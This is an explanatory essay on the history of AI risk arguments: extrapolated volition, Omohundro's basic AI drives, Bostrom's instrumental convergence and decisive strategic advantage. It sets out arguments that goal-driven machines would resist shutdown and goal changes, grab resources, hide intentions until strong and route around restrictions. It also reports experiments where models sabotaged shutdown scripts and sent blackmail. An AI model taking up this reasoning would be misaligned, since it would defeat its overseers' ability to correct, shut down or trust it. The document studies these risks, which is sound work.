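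A further objection is that the question "what would people want?" may not have a definite answer. Suppose that Ben, in the example, would come to favour the mill if he first spent a year discussing its profits with Ana, but oppose it if he first spent a year watching birds with Chloe. Both versions of Ben know more and have grown up further with others, so the four conditions don't favour either one. Yudkowsky would count this as spread, but the amount of spread then depends on which imagined histories the AI considers. The AI also needs a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, and the essay gives no way to choose one. If a strong wish counts five times as much as a weak one, 60 people with weak wishes outweigh 10 with strong ones by 60 to 50, but if it counts seven times as much, the 10 people win by 70 to 60.

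Very accurate prediction would raise a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could avoid this by predicting populations instead of individuals. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposal.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had long discussed these questions with Yudkowsky, proposed in 2010 to leave out most of the extrapolation. He doubted that people should hand their future to idealised versions of themselves, who might be so different that people would not recognise the resulting wishes as their own. Under his alternative, "coherent aggregated volition", a machine would start from people's actual goals and beliefs. It would look for a single set that was as close to these as possible while being consistent, compact and well supported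 by evidence. In the marsh example, the evidence about the well would correct Ana's belief, so this method could also lead to a clean well.

Builders can check Goertzel's method by asking living people what they think of the result, but it would preserve more of the faults people have now. In 1800, a compromise between existing views would probably have kept some form of slavery, as actual political compromises did. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to include moral growth because today's society may be tolerating something just as bad. But his plan depends on predicting how people would grow, and nobody can check those predictions until the growth has happened.

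### Whether language models have solved the problem

No machine of the time could have told either author whether a galaxy full of smileys would be a happy place. A modern language model, a program trained to predict text, will give a sensible answer to that question and to most everyday moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this counts against what Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had written. He said they had expected it to be very hard to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes roughly as a person would, in a form builders could inspect and use. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, well before any machine was powerful enough to be dangerous. He did not accuse them of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

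Yudkowsky and other defenders of MIRI replied that Barnett had misread the argument. They said they had always expected a capable machine to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had summarized this view in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

The early texts support this reply on the question of understanding. The machine Yudkowsky imagined in 2003 hid its intentions until it could win, which would require a good grasp of how people would react. In 2006 he explicitly agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish smileys from smiles. Extrapolated volition would work only if a machine could predict people's moral judgements better than they can themselves.

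But the same texts also treat specifying the goal as a great difficulty in its own right. In the message of June 2006, Yudkowsky said that builders would have to supply extra information to get the classification they wanted, and that neither computing power nor intelligence would solve this for them. In 2004, he wrote that an AI would have to ask people which rights they considered inalienable, because this "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". Much of it turned out to be recorded in ordinary writing, and language models learned it from there. The order of events also matters. In the smiley story, builders fix the machine's goal while it is too young to understand them, and by the time it understands, it is too powerful to correct. Barnett is right that builders now have a useful description of human values while they can still correct their machines, and the early writings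 did not anticipate this.

An accurate model of human judgement may still be a poor target for optimisation. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model to score well with the smaller models. Its score from the large model rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the scores from the smaller models kept rising. The smaller models had been accurate about ordinary answers but much less so about the unusual ones that the optimisation found. Yudkowsky had expected the same failure in a machine trained on pictures of smiles, once it met cases unlike those pictures. Today's models also represent the judgements people make now, contradictions included, which is closer to Goertzel's starting point than to an extrapolation of what people would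 want after long reflection.

Whether the models care is harder to test, because a model that had only learned which answers people approve of would pass most of the same tests as one that cared. Trained models usually do behave roughly in line with the values they describe, and anyone who thinks that caring is the hard part has to explain why ordinary training gets even this far. But a model that describes values correctly doesn't always act on them. In Anthropic's fictional office scenarios from 2025, some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail would be unethical, and then sent the threatening message.

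## The basic AI drives and the reasoning behind them

The fourth premise of the divergence argument is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and resist interference. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that rebellion is a human trait, which a machine would lack unless someone put it there. Omohundro's argument is compatible with this because it requires only a goal, not resentment or a fear of death. His standard example of such a goal was winning at chess.

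### From four drives to six

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), which presents the ideas of his first paper, Omohundro argued that we can use economics to predict some of the behaviour of a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Every physical or computational task uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A machine can achieve almost any goal better with more of these resources. He concluded that machines with very different goals would share four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

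Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. In a human body, if a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly smaller lungs would hurt, the heart should grow until the two effects balance. Omohundro expected machines to apply this principle to all their parts, including their memories. A machine would keep a detailed record of an encounter with a tiger, because the lesson might save it later, and would compress or delete memories unlikely to affect its decisions.

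To preserve itself, a machine might store copies of its utility function in safe places. A weak machine might also scramble its energy supply with a key that only it held. If a stronger machine attacked, the weak one could destroy the key and make the energy useless, so the stronger one would do better to trade. Omohundro thought the drive to acquire resources was behind most of the frightening scenarios. For example, a chess machine might try to build a spaceship, since most resources are in space. He was more hopeful about creativity, the search for new ways to achieve a goal, which he thought could lead to music, love and poetry. But a machine would write poetry for this reason only if poetry served its goal, and poetry probably wouldn't help a machine win at chess.

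The 2008 paper has a longer list of drives. Omohundro counted self-improvement and rationality as drives, whereas in the 2007 talk he had described them as the process that led to the other drives. He separated protecting the utility function from protecting the machine, and added a drive to avoid counterfeit utility, meaning false signals of success. He combined acquiring resources and using them efficiently into one topic, and no longer listed creativity separately. The new order follows the argument, in which a machine improves itself, becomes more rational as it does so, and then protects the goal it has made explicit and gathers resources for it.

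### Why a machine would improve itself

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it will win over the next ten years. If it plays 1,000 games a year and wins 60 per cent of them, it expects 6,000 wins. A better search method that raised its win rate to 80 per cent would increase that to 8,000. In his talk on the 2008 paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro pointed out that such a change is especially valuable because it improves everything the machine does afterwards.

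A mistake in the rewrite would last just as long. Let *q* be the probability that the rewrite damages the robot's goal and the new version never plays chess again. The expected number of wins is 8,000 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 6,000 only if *q* is below 25 per cent. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself before making the change. It also has a reason to write its goal down clearly, since later versions will change themselves too and could lose a goal buried in the code.

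This reasoning applies only to a machine that can consider changing its own code and predict the results. Omohundro said that his argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, took the paper to be about AI that already existed, and objected that such systems do not have goals in the way people do. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs. They search only through board positions, which do not include the power switch, so more computing power would not lead them to protect it. A "sufficiently powerful" system must therefore have not only skill at its task but also a model of the world that includes itself.

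### How to lose money on three cities

Omohundro next argued that a self-improving machine will come to have a utility function, whatever its original design, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In his 2007 example, a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley would waste money travelling in a circle.

Suppose this person has $300 and will pay $10 for each move to a city he prefers. He pays to go to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. He is now back where he started, has $270 left, and still prefers San Francisco. After ten rounds he has no money left, although he considered each of the 30 moves an improvement. Philosophers call this a money pump.

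A person who can give each city a number and always prefers the higher one avoids this trap. If Palo Alto gets 1, San Francisco 2 and Berkeley 3, he moves at most twice and then stays in Berkeley. No set of numbers can represent the circular preferences, because Palo Alto's number would have to be both lower and higher than Berkeley's.

When a choice has uncertain results, ranking the possible outcomes is not enough, because it also matters how much better one is than another. Suppose the traveller values Palo Alto at 0 and Berkeley at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to San Francisco and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Berkeley and a 40 per cent chance of Palo Alto, San Francisco is worth 0.6.

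Beliefs have to be consistent as well. Suppose someone thinks a horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning and also a 60 per cent chance of not winning. She considers $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the horse wins, and also for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $120 and gets back $100 whatever happens in the race, so a bookmaker can take $20 from her without knowing anything about horses. Omohundro called such offers "Dutch bets", though a set of bets like this is usually called a Dutch book.

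John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the basic theorem about such choices in the 1940s, and later economists extended it to cases where nobody knows the true probabilities. They started from conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that a complicated AI system must meet these conditions, so he argued from what the system would lose by breaking them. He concluded that an agent with none of these weaknesses acts as if it chose the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), just as the route planner chooses a road.

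Evolution also removes inconsistencies, but only those that cause trouble. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common for long enough, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. By contrast, a self-improving machine could search its own design for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, and Omohundro expected it to remove them unless the repair took too many resources.

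### Does self-improvement lead to a utility function?

The theorem shows that certain preferences carry a risk of loss, but not that a machine will get rid of them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post that examines the 2008 paper, makes this objection and adds that some humans don't want to improve themselves. Omohundro had cited the $8 billion human self-improvement industry in support of his view, but its sales are compatible with the objection, since many people never buy the books.

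Repairing an inconsistency also takes resources. Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. If a machine expects to lose $30 to a money pump once in ten years, it would be foolish to spend $1,000 on computing power to prevent this. Omohundro allowed for such trade-offs, so his conclusion should be that machines will remove the inconsistencies that would lose them more than the repair would use, which is a weaker claim than that they will become perfectly rational.

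The philosopher Bales set out the modern form of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. The argument is that unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Sophisticated systems will probably avoid such losses, so they will probably maximise expected utility. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but he thought people could learn how to model advanced AI from the reasons it fails.

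However, an agent can avoid exploitation without having a complete set of preferences. Suppose a woman owns a bicycle and $10. She cannot decide between keeping both and having a canoe, because the options are so different, and she cannot decide between the canoe and the bicycle alone either. She might swap the bicycle and the $10 for the canoe, and then the canoe for the bicycle, which would leave her $10 poorer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The woman would then refuse the second swap, though no single utility function describes her preferences.

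Another difficulty is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may refer to whole histories. The traveller who circles the Bay Area until his money runs out is maximising utility if he values the circling itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point in 2018 to argue that theorems about consistency do not by themselves imply that a machine will pursue goals in the outside world. To predict that a machine will seek resources, one also has to assume that it cares about results such as games won or paperclips made.

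This extra assumption is plausible for many machines, because people build machines to get results. But then the prediction rests mainly on what builders want and how they train their systems, and much less on a law that all self-improving minds must follow. Omohundro's later steps can still hold, because a machine with a few inconsistent preferences may plan well enough to see that it cannot play chess if someone unplugs it.

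### The chess robot's sums

The following table compares four possible futures for the robot with 6,000 expected wins. In the third, its owners change its goal so that it spends half its time on checkers. In the fourth, it stops playing for six months to obtain more computing power, which raises its success rate to 80 per cent.

| Future | Chess games played | Share won | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
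| Nothing changes | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Someone switches it off now | 0 | – | 0 |
| It accepts the new goal | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| It gets more computing power | 9,500 | 80% | 7,600 |

The robot scores each future by its wins, so it has a reason to prevent the second and third futures and to bring about the fourth, even though its utility function contains nothing about survival, loyalty to a goal or wealth. A robot with the new goal might rate its 5,000 games of checkers highly, but the robot makes the decision with the goal it has now.

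If the robot has even a 1 per cent chance of preventing the shutdown, trying is worth 60 expected wins, against none if it gives in. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) took this reasoning further. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it gains by killing him, since its utility function does not penalise murder. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, and more computers for its calculations, so it has reasons to rob banks and break into other people's machines.

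In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the argument about shutdown to one sentence, whose central premise is that "being turned off means that you play no chess". He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to his friends. At Omohundro's early lectures, he had expected people to start thinking about safe designs, but some stood up, red in the face, to object.

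The logic is simple, but its result depends on the details. Suppose the owners want to switch the robot off for a week of repairs. It would miss about 19 games, of which it would have won 12. If resisting carried a 10 per cent risk of being scrapped, the robot would lose 600 expected wins by resisting, so it would let the repairs go ahead. If the repairs improved its play, it might even ask for them. The exact wording of the goal also matters. A robot that counts only its own wins has a strong reason to stop its owners from replacing it with a better model, but one that counts wins by any robot might accept replacement if it trusted the new model to play as much chess.

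Whether a robot produces counterfeit utility, which Yudkowsky had discussed as wireheading, also depends on how its goal is worded. If the goal is to raise the count of wins in its memory, the robot can stop playing and change the number directly. Omohundro compared such a robot to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains and ignored food. If the goal is to win actual games, changing the number achieves nothing, and the robot has a reason to keep its records accurate. This solution assumes that builders know how to make a goal refer to the games rather than the record of them, which is part of the difficulty behind the argument's third premise.

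### When a machine would change its own goal

Omohundro described three cases in which a machine would not protect its utility function. In one, the machine has a deliberately odd goal, to spend as much time as possible with a utility function that equals zero, so it replaces its utility function with zero. In another, the machine has so little memory that it deletes parts of its goal that it doesn't expect to need.

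He credited the third case to Carl Shulman, a researcher who also wrote for the Singularity Institute. Suppose a rival could steal computers worth 1,000 wins to the chess robot. After the theft, the robot would lose another 200 wins by punishing the rival and would gain nothing. The rival can predict that the robot will not punish it, so it has no reason to fear the robot. But if the robot changes its utility function to value punishing thieves, and lets the rival see the change, its threat becomes believable. The rival stays away, and the robot keeps its computers without having to punish anyone.

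In 2013 Omohundro added cases in which pressure might lead a machine to change its goals. A very poor system might accept money to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. A defeated military system might agree to a partial change of goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal one might adopt respect for the law as a goal to stay out of prison. In the table, the robot loses half its expected wins if it takes up checkers, but if the only alternative is an immediate shutdown, it gains 3,000 wins by agreeing. People who could credibly threaten to switch it off could therefore change its goal without resistance.

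In all these exceptions, the machine is certain of its goal. Yudkowsky's 2001 design and Russell's later work suggest a more useful exception, in which a machine is unsure of its goal and treats a correction as information about it. The chess robot resists the change because it is sure that only chess counts. If it thought its owners might have meant "board games", it could have a reason to accept the change.

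### Fences, revulsion and better goals

Omohundro doubted that restrictions would stop a machine from modifying itself. In his 2008 talk, he considered denying a system access to its own code, or making it feel a kind of nausea whenever it thought about changing itself. He expected an intelligent machine to look for a way around either measure. For example, it could leave its own code alone and build another program to do the forbidden work.

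He later gave a comic illustration. The chess robot's builders find that it robs people at cash machines, so they give it a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of one. The robot then robs people just outside the ten-foot line. If they teach it that stealing is wrong, it looks for a way to take money that does not count as stealing, because each rule blocks only one method and the robot still has a use for money.

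In 2007, Omohundro mentioned a broader remedy, which was to limit the total resources a machine may use, but he thought a machine with such limits would still be under pressure to get more if it could. He mainly recommended choosing the utility function with great care and including human values in it. He compared this to the work of the American founders, who decided what rights citizens should have and then designed a constitution to secure them. He wanted people outside technology to take part in the choice, and he praised Bhutan for measuring national happiness.

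By 2013 Omohundro also wanted laws and enforcement for machines, similar to those for humans. He cited an estimate that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population but commit more than half of serious crimes, and observed that human society usually restrains them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because human sociopaths are about as capable as the police who restrain them. Enforcement may work among many machines of similar power, but if one machine were far more capable than all the others, nobody could enforce the law against it.

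He also proposed developing AI in stages. The first systems would run only on specified hardware, for a limited time and with a fixed supply of energy, and engineers would prove mathematically that the systems stayed within these limits. People would then use them to help design more capable ones. This is the most practical of his remedies, because work can start before anyone settles what human values are. However, a proof covers only the mathematical model of the hardware, and a machine with a reason to escape could look for places where the real hardware differs from the model.

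### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

In the second half of his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that people could predict some of the behaviour of superintelligent machines, even though the orthogonality thesis allows any level of intelligence to go with almost any goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources.

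Bostrom took the basic idea from Omohundro but did not need the claim that self-improvement turns every machine into a utility maximiser. In his version, an agent only has to be intelligent enough to see what would help it achieve its goals. He also argued that for a program that can copy itself, preserving its goal matters more than survival, which people usually put first. Such a program may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, provided that some copy continues to pursue its goal.

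Bostrom gave exceptions to most items on his list. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Better technology may not be worth the effort of learning to use it. But Bostrom thought that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources.

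One of his examples is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there may still be a small chance that it miscounted. Suppose it puts the probability that it counted correctly at 99.9 per cent, and another inspection would raise this to 99.99 per cent. If success is worth 1, the inspection adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. The next might add 0.00009. As long as inspections don't reduce its utility and no other action would add more, the machine will go on building equipment to check its paperclips. If each inspection reduced its utility by even 0.0005, it would stop after the first. The example shows that small goals are not automatically safe, but it depends heavily on the machine having no reason at all to stop.

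Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. Hibbard went further in 2014, arguing that what Omohundro called drives, and others called instrumental goals, are simply actions. On his view, the chess robot's only goal is to win games, and it disables its off switch for the same reason it moves a bishop, because it calculates that doing so will help it win.

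The distinction affects how builders would prevent a machine from resisting shutdown. A machine with a drive to survive would resist in every situation, and builders might look for the drive and remove it. If resistance is just an action, it may appear in some situations and not others, and builders have to change the goal or the situation because there is no separate drive to remove. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it, which fits Hibbard's account quite well, but the word "drive" has encouraged people to imagine a machine with instincts.

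Researchers have tried to state the thesis mathematically, with mixed results. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, one of which the agent does not care about. They proved that if the agent can get more resources out of that region than it puts in, and can use them to do better elsewhere, then every best plan involves taking them. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region but gains more elsewhere than it loses there. Their agent knows everything relevant and stands outside its universe, so the model represents self-preservation only crudely. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. For example, if shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leads to three others,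 and the four rewards are random, there is a three in four chance that the best outcome requires staying on. Turner later warned that such results about optimal choices are a poor guide to what trained systems will do. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

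### When cooperation pays better

A useful subgoal may not be worth pursuing if it takes more resources than it gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to people who expect machines to leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold about ten times as much per square metre. A machine that could use the asteroid belt might still take Earth's energy too, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. This reasoning is sound for a machine that nobody could resist, but for any other machine, human resistance is one of the main reasons that taking the energy might not be worthwhile.

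Shulman examined such cases in *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010). He argued that a machine without overwhelming power may do better by cooperating with people than by fighting them, depending on its chance of winning, what people offer it and how much it values additional resources.

Suppose people let a machine have 20 units of resources for as long as it cooperates. It could instead try to seize all 100 units, but it would get nothing if it failed. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it gains by rebelling when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If its utility is the square root of its resources, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, 100 units are worth 10 and 20 units are worth about 4.5. It should then rebel only if its chance of success is above about 45 per cent. A machine that had no use for more than 20 units would gain nothing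 by rebelling, as long as it trusted people to keep letting it have them.

Waser's case for ethical machines relied on the gains from trade. Shulman's case adds the risk of losing, and it suggests that builders could design machines that value extra resources less and make sure that the machines gain from cooperating. But the incentive to cooperate also depends on the machine's chance of success. If that rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the machine becomes more capable, the first two machines in the example will both turn against people without any change in their goals. Bostrom gave the same warning about a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might behave well while this helped it to calculate more digits, and then take "a sinister turn" once it could do better by destroying humanity.

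A machine that may become stronger later also has a reason to wait, so its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. But waiting is risky if people are likely to inspect it, change its goal or replace it in the meantime. It might then act early, when its chances are poor, and fail where everyone could see it. The drives alone do not determine whether a machine will wait or act early.

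### Language models and the off switch

Current language models can describe their own situation and use a computer, so researchers can test whether they interfere with a shutdown. In a 2025 Palisade Research experiment, OpenAI's o3 usually sabotaged the shutdown program to keep solving problems, and occasionally did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

In a larger study, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models rarely or never interfered with shutdown, while the worst did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite explicit instructions not to. The wording and position of the instructions also made a large difference. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general rules.

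Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suggested instead that the models interfered because their instructions conflicted. The models had been told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that the model was trying to finish its assigned work, and saw no sign that it valued its own survival. They then added an instruction that the model must allow the shutdown even if this prevented it from completing the task. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did o3 and a smaller OpenAI model.

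Ambiguity therefore explains much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. When Palisade tried clearer instructions of its own, models interfered less often, but some, including o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still did so at times. Palisade suggested that training might be responsible. Developers reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems, and models may learn from this to get round obstacles more reliably than to follow instructions.

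The explanation from ambiguity is also closer to Omohundro's argument than it first appears. His chess robot protects the switch so that it can finish its games, not because it values survival for its own sake, and Gemini similarly removed an obstacle to finishing its problems. But the robot's utility function counts only wins, so no instruction would persuade it to accept a shutdown. Gemini changed its behaviour as soon as someone made the priority clear, which suggests that it took its goal largely from the instructions and did not have a fixed goal of its own.

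## How the pieces were joined between 2008 and 2014

By the end of 2008, every premise of the divergence argument was in print, but nobody had set out all five together. Over the next six years, people at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford put them together. Their citations are the best evidence of who took which ideas from whom, but this evidence is incomplete because they also talked and wrote to one another often.

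### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

Yudkowsky combined most of the premises in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject. He thanked Bostrom, Hanson, Hibbard and Goertzel for their comments, so some of the argument's critics read the chapter before publication. On a mailing list, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it from *Creating Friendly AI*.

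In the chapter, Yudkowsky warned against what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future will contain such cheesecakes only if its goals lead it to bake them. He found the same error in the claims that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, and that it would save millions of lives with new medicines because it could. The divergence argument therefore needs premises about goals, since its premises about speed and correction concern only what a machine could do.

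Yudkowsky supported the second premise, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, by asking readers to imagine a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He meant the map to stop people from assuming that an AI would share their motives, and he also warned them against generalising about what "AIs" would want. He supported the third premise, that good goals are hard to specify, with the distinction between technical and philosophical failure and the example of the smiling faces.

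Yudkowsky also answered Vinge's claim that nobody can predict a mind much cleverer than their own. He argued that someone who knew a powerful optimizer's goal could predict roughly what it would bring about without being able to follow its plans. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns, but she can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

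The chapter contains only part of the fourth premise, about resources and resistance. In its best-known line, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He gave no general reason to expect that almost any goal would lead a machine to gather resources and resist interference. He did not cite Omohundro, whose papers on the subject came after the draft. He did cite Good and Vinge on the growth of intelligence, Moravec on copying brains into computers, and Bostrom on existential risk.

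The fifth premise, that people could not correct the result, appears as a "first-mover effect". Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans crossed the important thresholds a little earlier and now have all the technology. If the first machine to cross some threshold of self-improvement gained a similar lead, the future would depend mainly on that machine's goals, and people would have to get those goals right on the first try.

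Yudkowsky sorted remedies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one competent group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. He thought that giving up a technology, as Joy had proposed, would usually require unanimity, which he considered impossible. If a single unfriendly machine could cause a catastrophe that friendly ones could not prevent, then continuing to build AIs would eventually lead to one. He hoped that the first-mover effect would make a local strategy possible, since one safe machine might be enough if it came first. He thought a sharp jump in intelligence was likely but admitted that he could not calculate its probability.

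### A short summary in 2010

Two years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) condensed the institute's case into a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They put the fourth premise near the beginning, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", and cited Omohundro for it. They argued that human survival requires scarce resources, and that machines may have other uses for them. Machines with access to data networks and robots might, for example, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

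On the first premise, they weighed the feedback from better AI against diminishing returns, and expected a high rate of improvement, partly because of a possible glut of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, the available computing power may far exceed what the right program needs by the time somebody writes it. For example, if the program needs a thousand processors to match one human researcher and its owner has ten million, the owner has the equivalent of ten thousand researchers on the first day.

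The summary supports the third premise with a few sentences about how human values are extremely complicated and can't be identified by introspection. It supports the fifth more briefly, saying that unsafe machines might imitate benevolence until they were powerful, and might improve faster than researchers could develop safety measures. For the second premise it gives no separate argument. It mentions an "enormous design space of possible minds", but doesn't explain why a very intelligent machine would not work out better goals for itself.

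Its reading list shows where the parts came from. It recommends Omohundro on self-modifying systems, three papers by Bostrom on extinction, ethics and evolutionary pressures, and, for an overview, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The references also include Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, but not Moravec.

### Three papers from 2012

In January 2011, Anna Salamon and Bostrom published *The Intelligence Explosion*, the abstract of a planned paper on the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, the evidence for them and why it mattered. Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, so the plan linked it with Bostrom's institute. By the time the paper appeared in 2012, as *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as her co-author.

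Muehlhauser and Salamon touched on the whole argument, but they spent most of their paper on the first premise, which concerns whether very capable machines will arrive. They listed advantages that a machine would have over a brain, such as more computing power, faster communication between its parts, and the ability to edit and copy itself. Training a new human expert takes decades, while copying a trained program may take minutes. They covered the premises about goals much more briefly, drawing on Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. On the fifth premise, they compared humans with chimpanzees, who are in no position to negotiate with people.

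In the same book, Muehlhauser and Helm gave a fuller version of the third premise, using their example of a genie that enforces a moral theory to the letter.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, a central text of the argument, presents the second and fourth premises as the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. It largely assumes the first, and a footnote refers readers to other work on the difficulty of giving a machine chosen goals. Writing within twenty years of Vinge's essay, Bostrom cited Omohundro, Shulman, Chalmers and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but not Good, Vinge or Moravec, whose writings had first made the subject known.

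His claim about resources is also stronger for a machine without rivals, so the most alarming version of the fourth premise assumes that one machine is already far ahead of all others. Bostrom argued that even a machine whose goals concern only one small region of space would, if it had no rivals, have reason to harvest the rest of the universe. It could use the extra matter to calculate better ways of using its region and to defend it. Once it could build probes that copy themselves, it would need to launch only one successful probe to start. But if a machine is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, Bostrom wrote, strategic considerations may qualify the thesis in ways that nobody fully understands.

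### Superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues for all five premises, and it cites the older writers again, including Good, Vinge and Moravec. For the first, Bostrom wrote the growth of intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a machine supplies more and more of the effort itself and recalcitrance stays low, growth accelerates. The ratio of the two, like the exponent in the earlier growth equation, does not determine how hard later improvements will be. Thorstad lists the book and Chalmers's work among the long philosophical defences of this premise.

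The book mainly adds a link between the first premise and the fifth. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains one depends on how its lead compares with the speed of progress. If two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months behind, the leader's advantage depends on how much a project can improve in six months.

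| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times |

Bostrom looked at past technological races and found that rivals usually followed within months or a few years. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. A six-month lead could be overwhelming if AI progress took weeks, but trivial if it took decades.

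Those with a large lead don't have to use it. The United States, for example, did not conquer the world while it alone had the bomb. Bostrom thought a machine might be less hesitant, because human leaders often value additional power less once they have a lot, dislike gambling with what they have, and depend on subordinates who may disobey. A machine might have none of these restraints. This is plausible for a machine that maximises an unbounded goal, but his 2012 thesis does not imply anything about how common such machines would be.

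In the chapter *Is the default outcome doom?*, Bostrom combined these ideas into one argument. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage and form a singleton, a single agency with no serious rivals. It need not share human values, according to the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence implies that it would probably want unlimited resources, and humans are made of resources and might interfere. A simple final goal is also easier to build into a machine than human values are, so careless builders are likely to produce a dangerous machine. Bostrom phrased the title as a question, and he spent much of the rest of the book on ways to avoid doom.

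### Why people could not correct the mistake

The last premise seems the easiest to deny, because people can unplug machines. In 1970, Good had already described a machine that could prevent this without force, by making sure its operators were well paid. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argued that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful", so its builders had to give it the right motives at the start.

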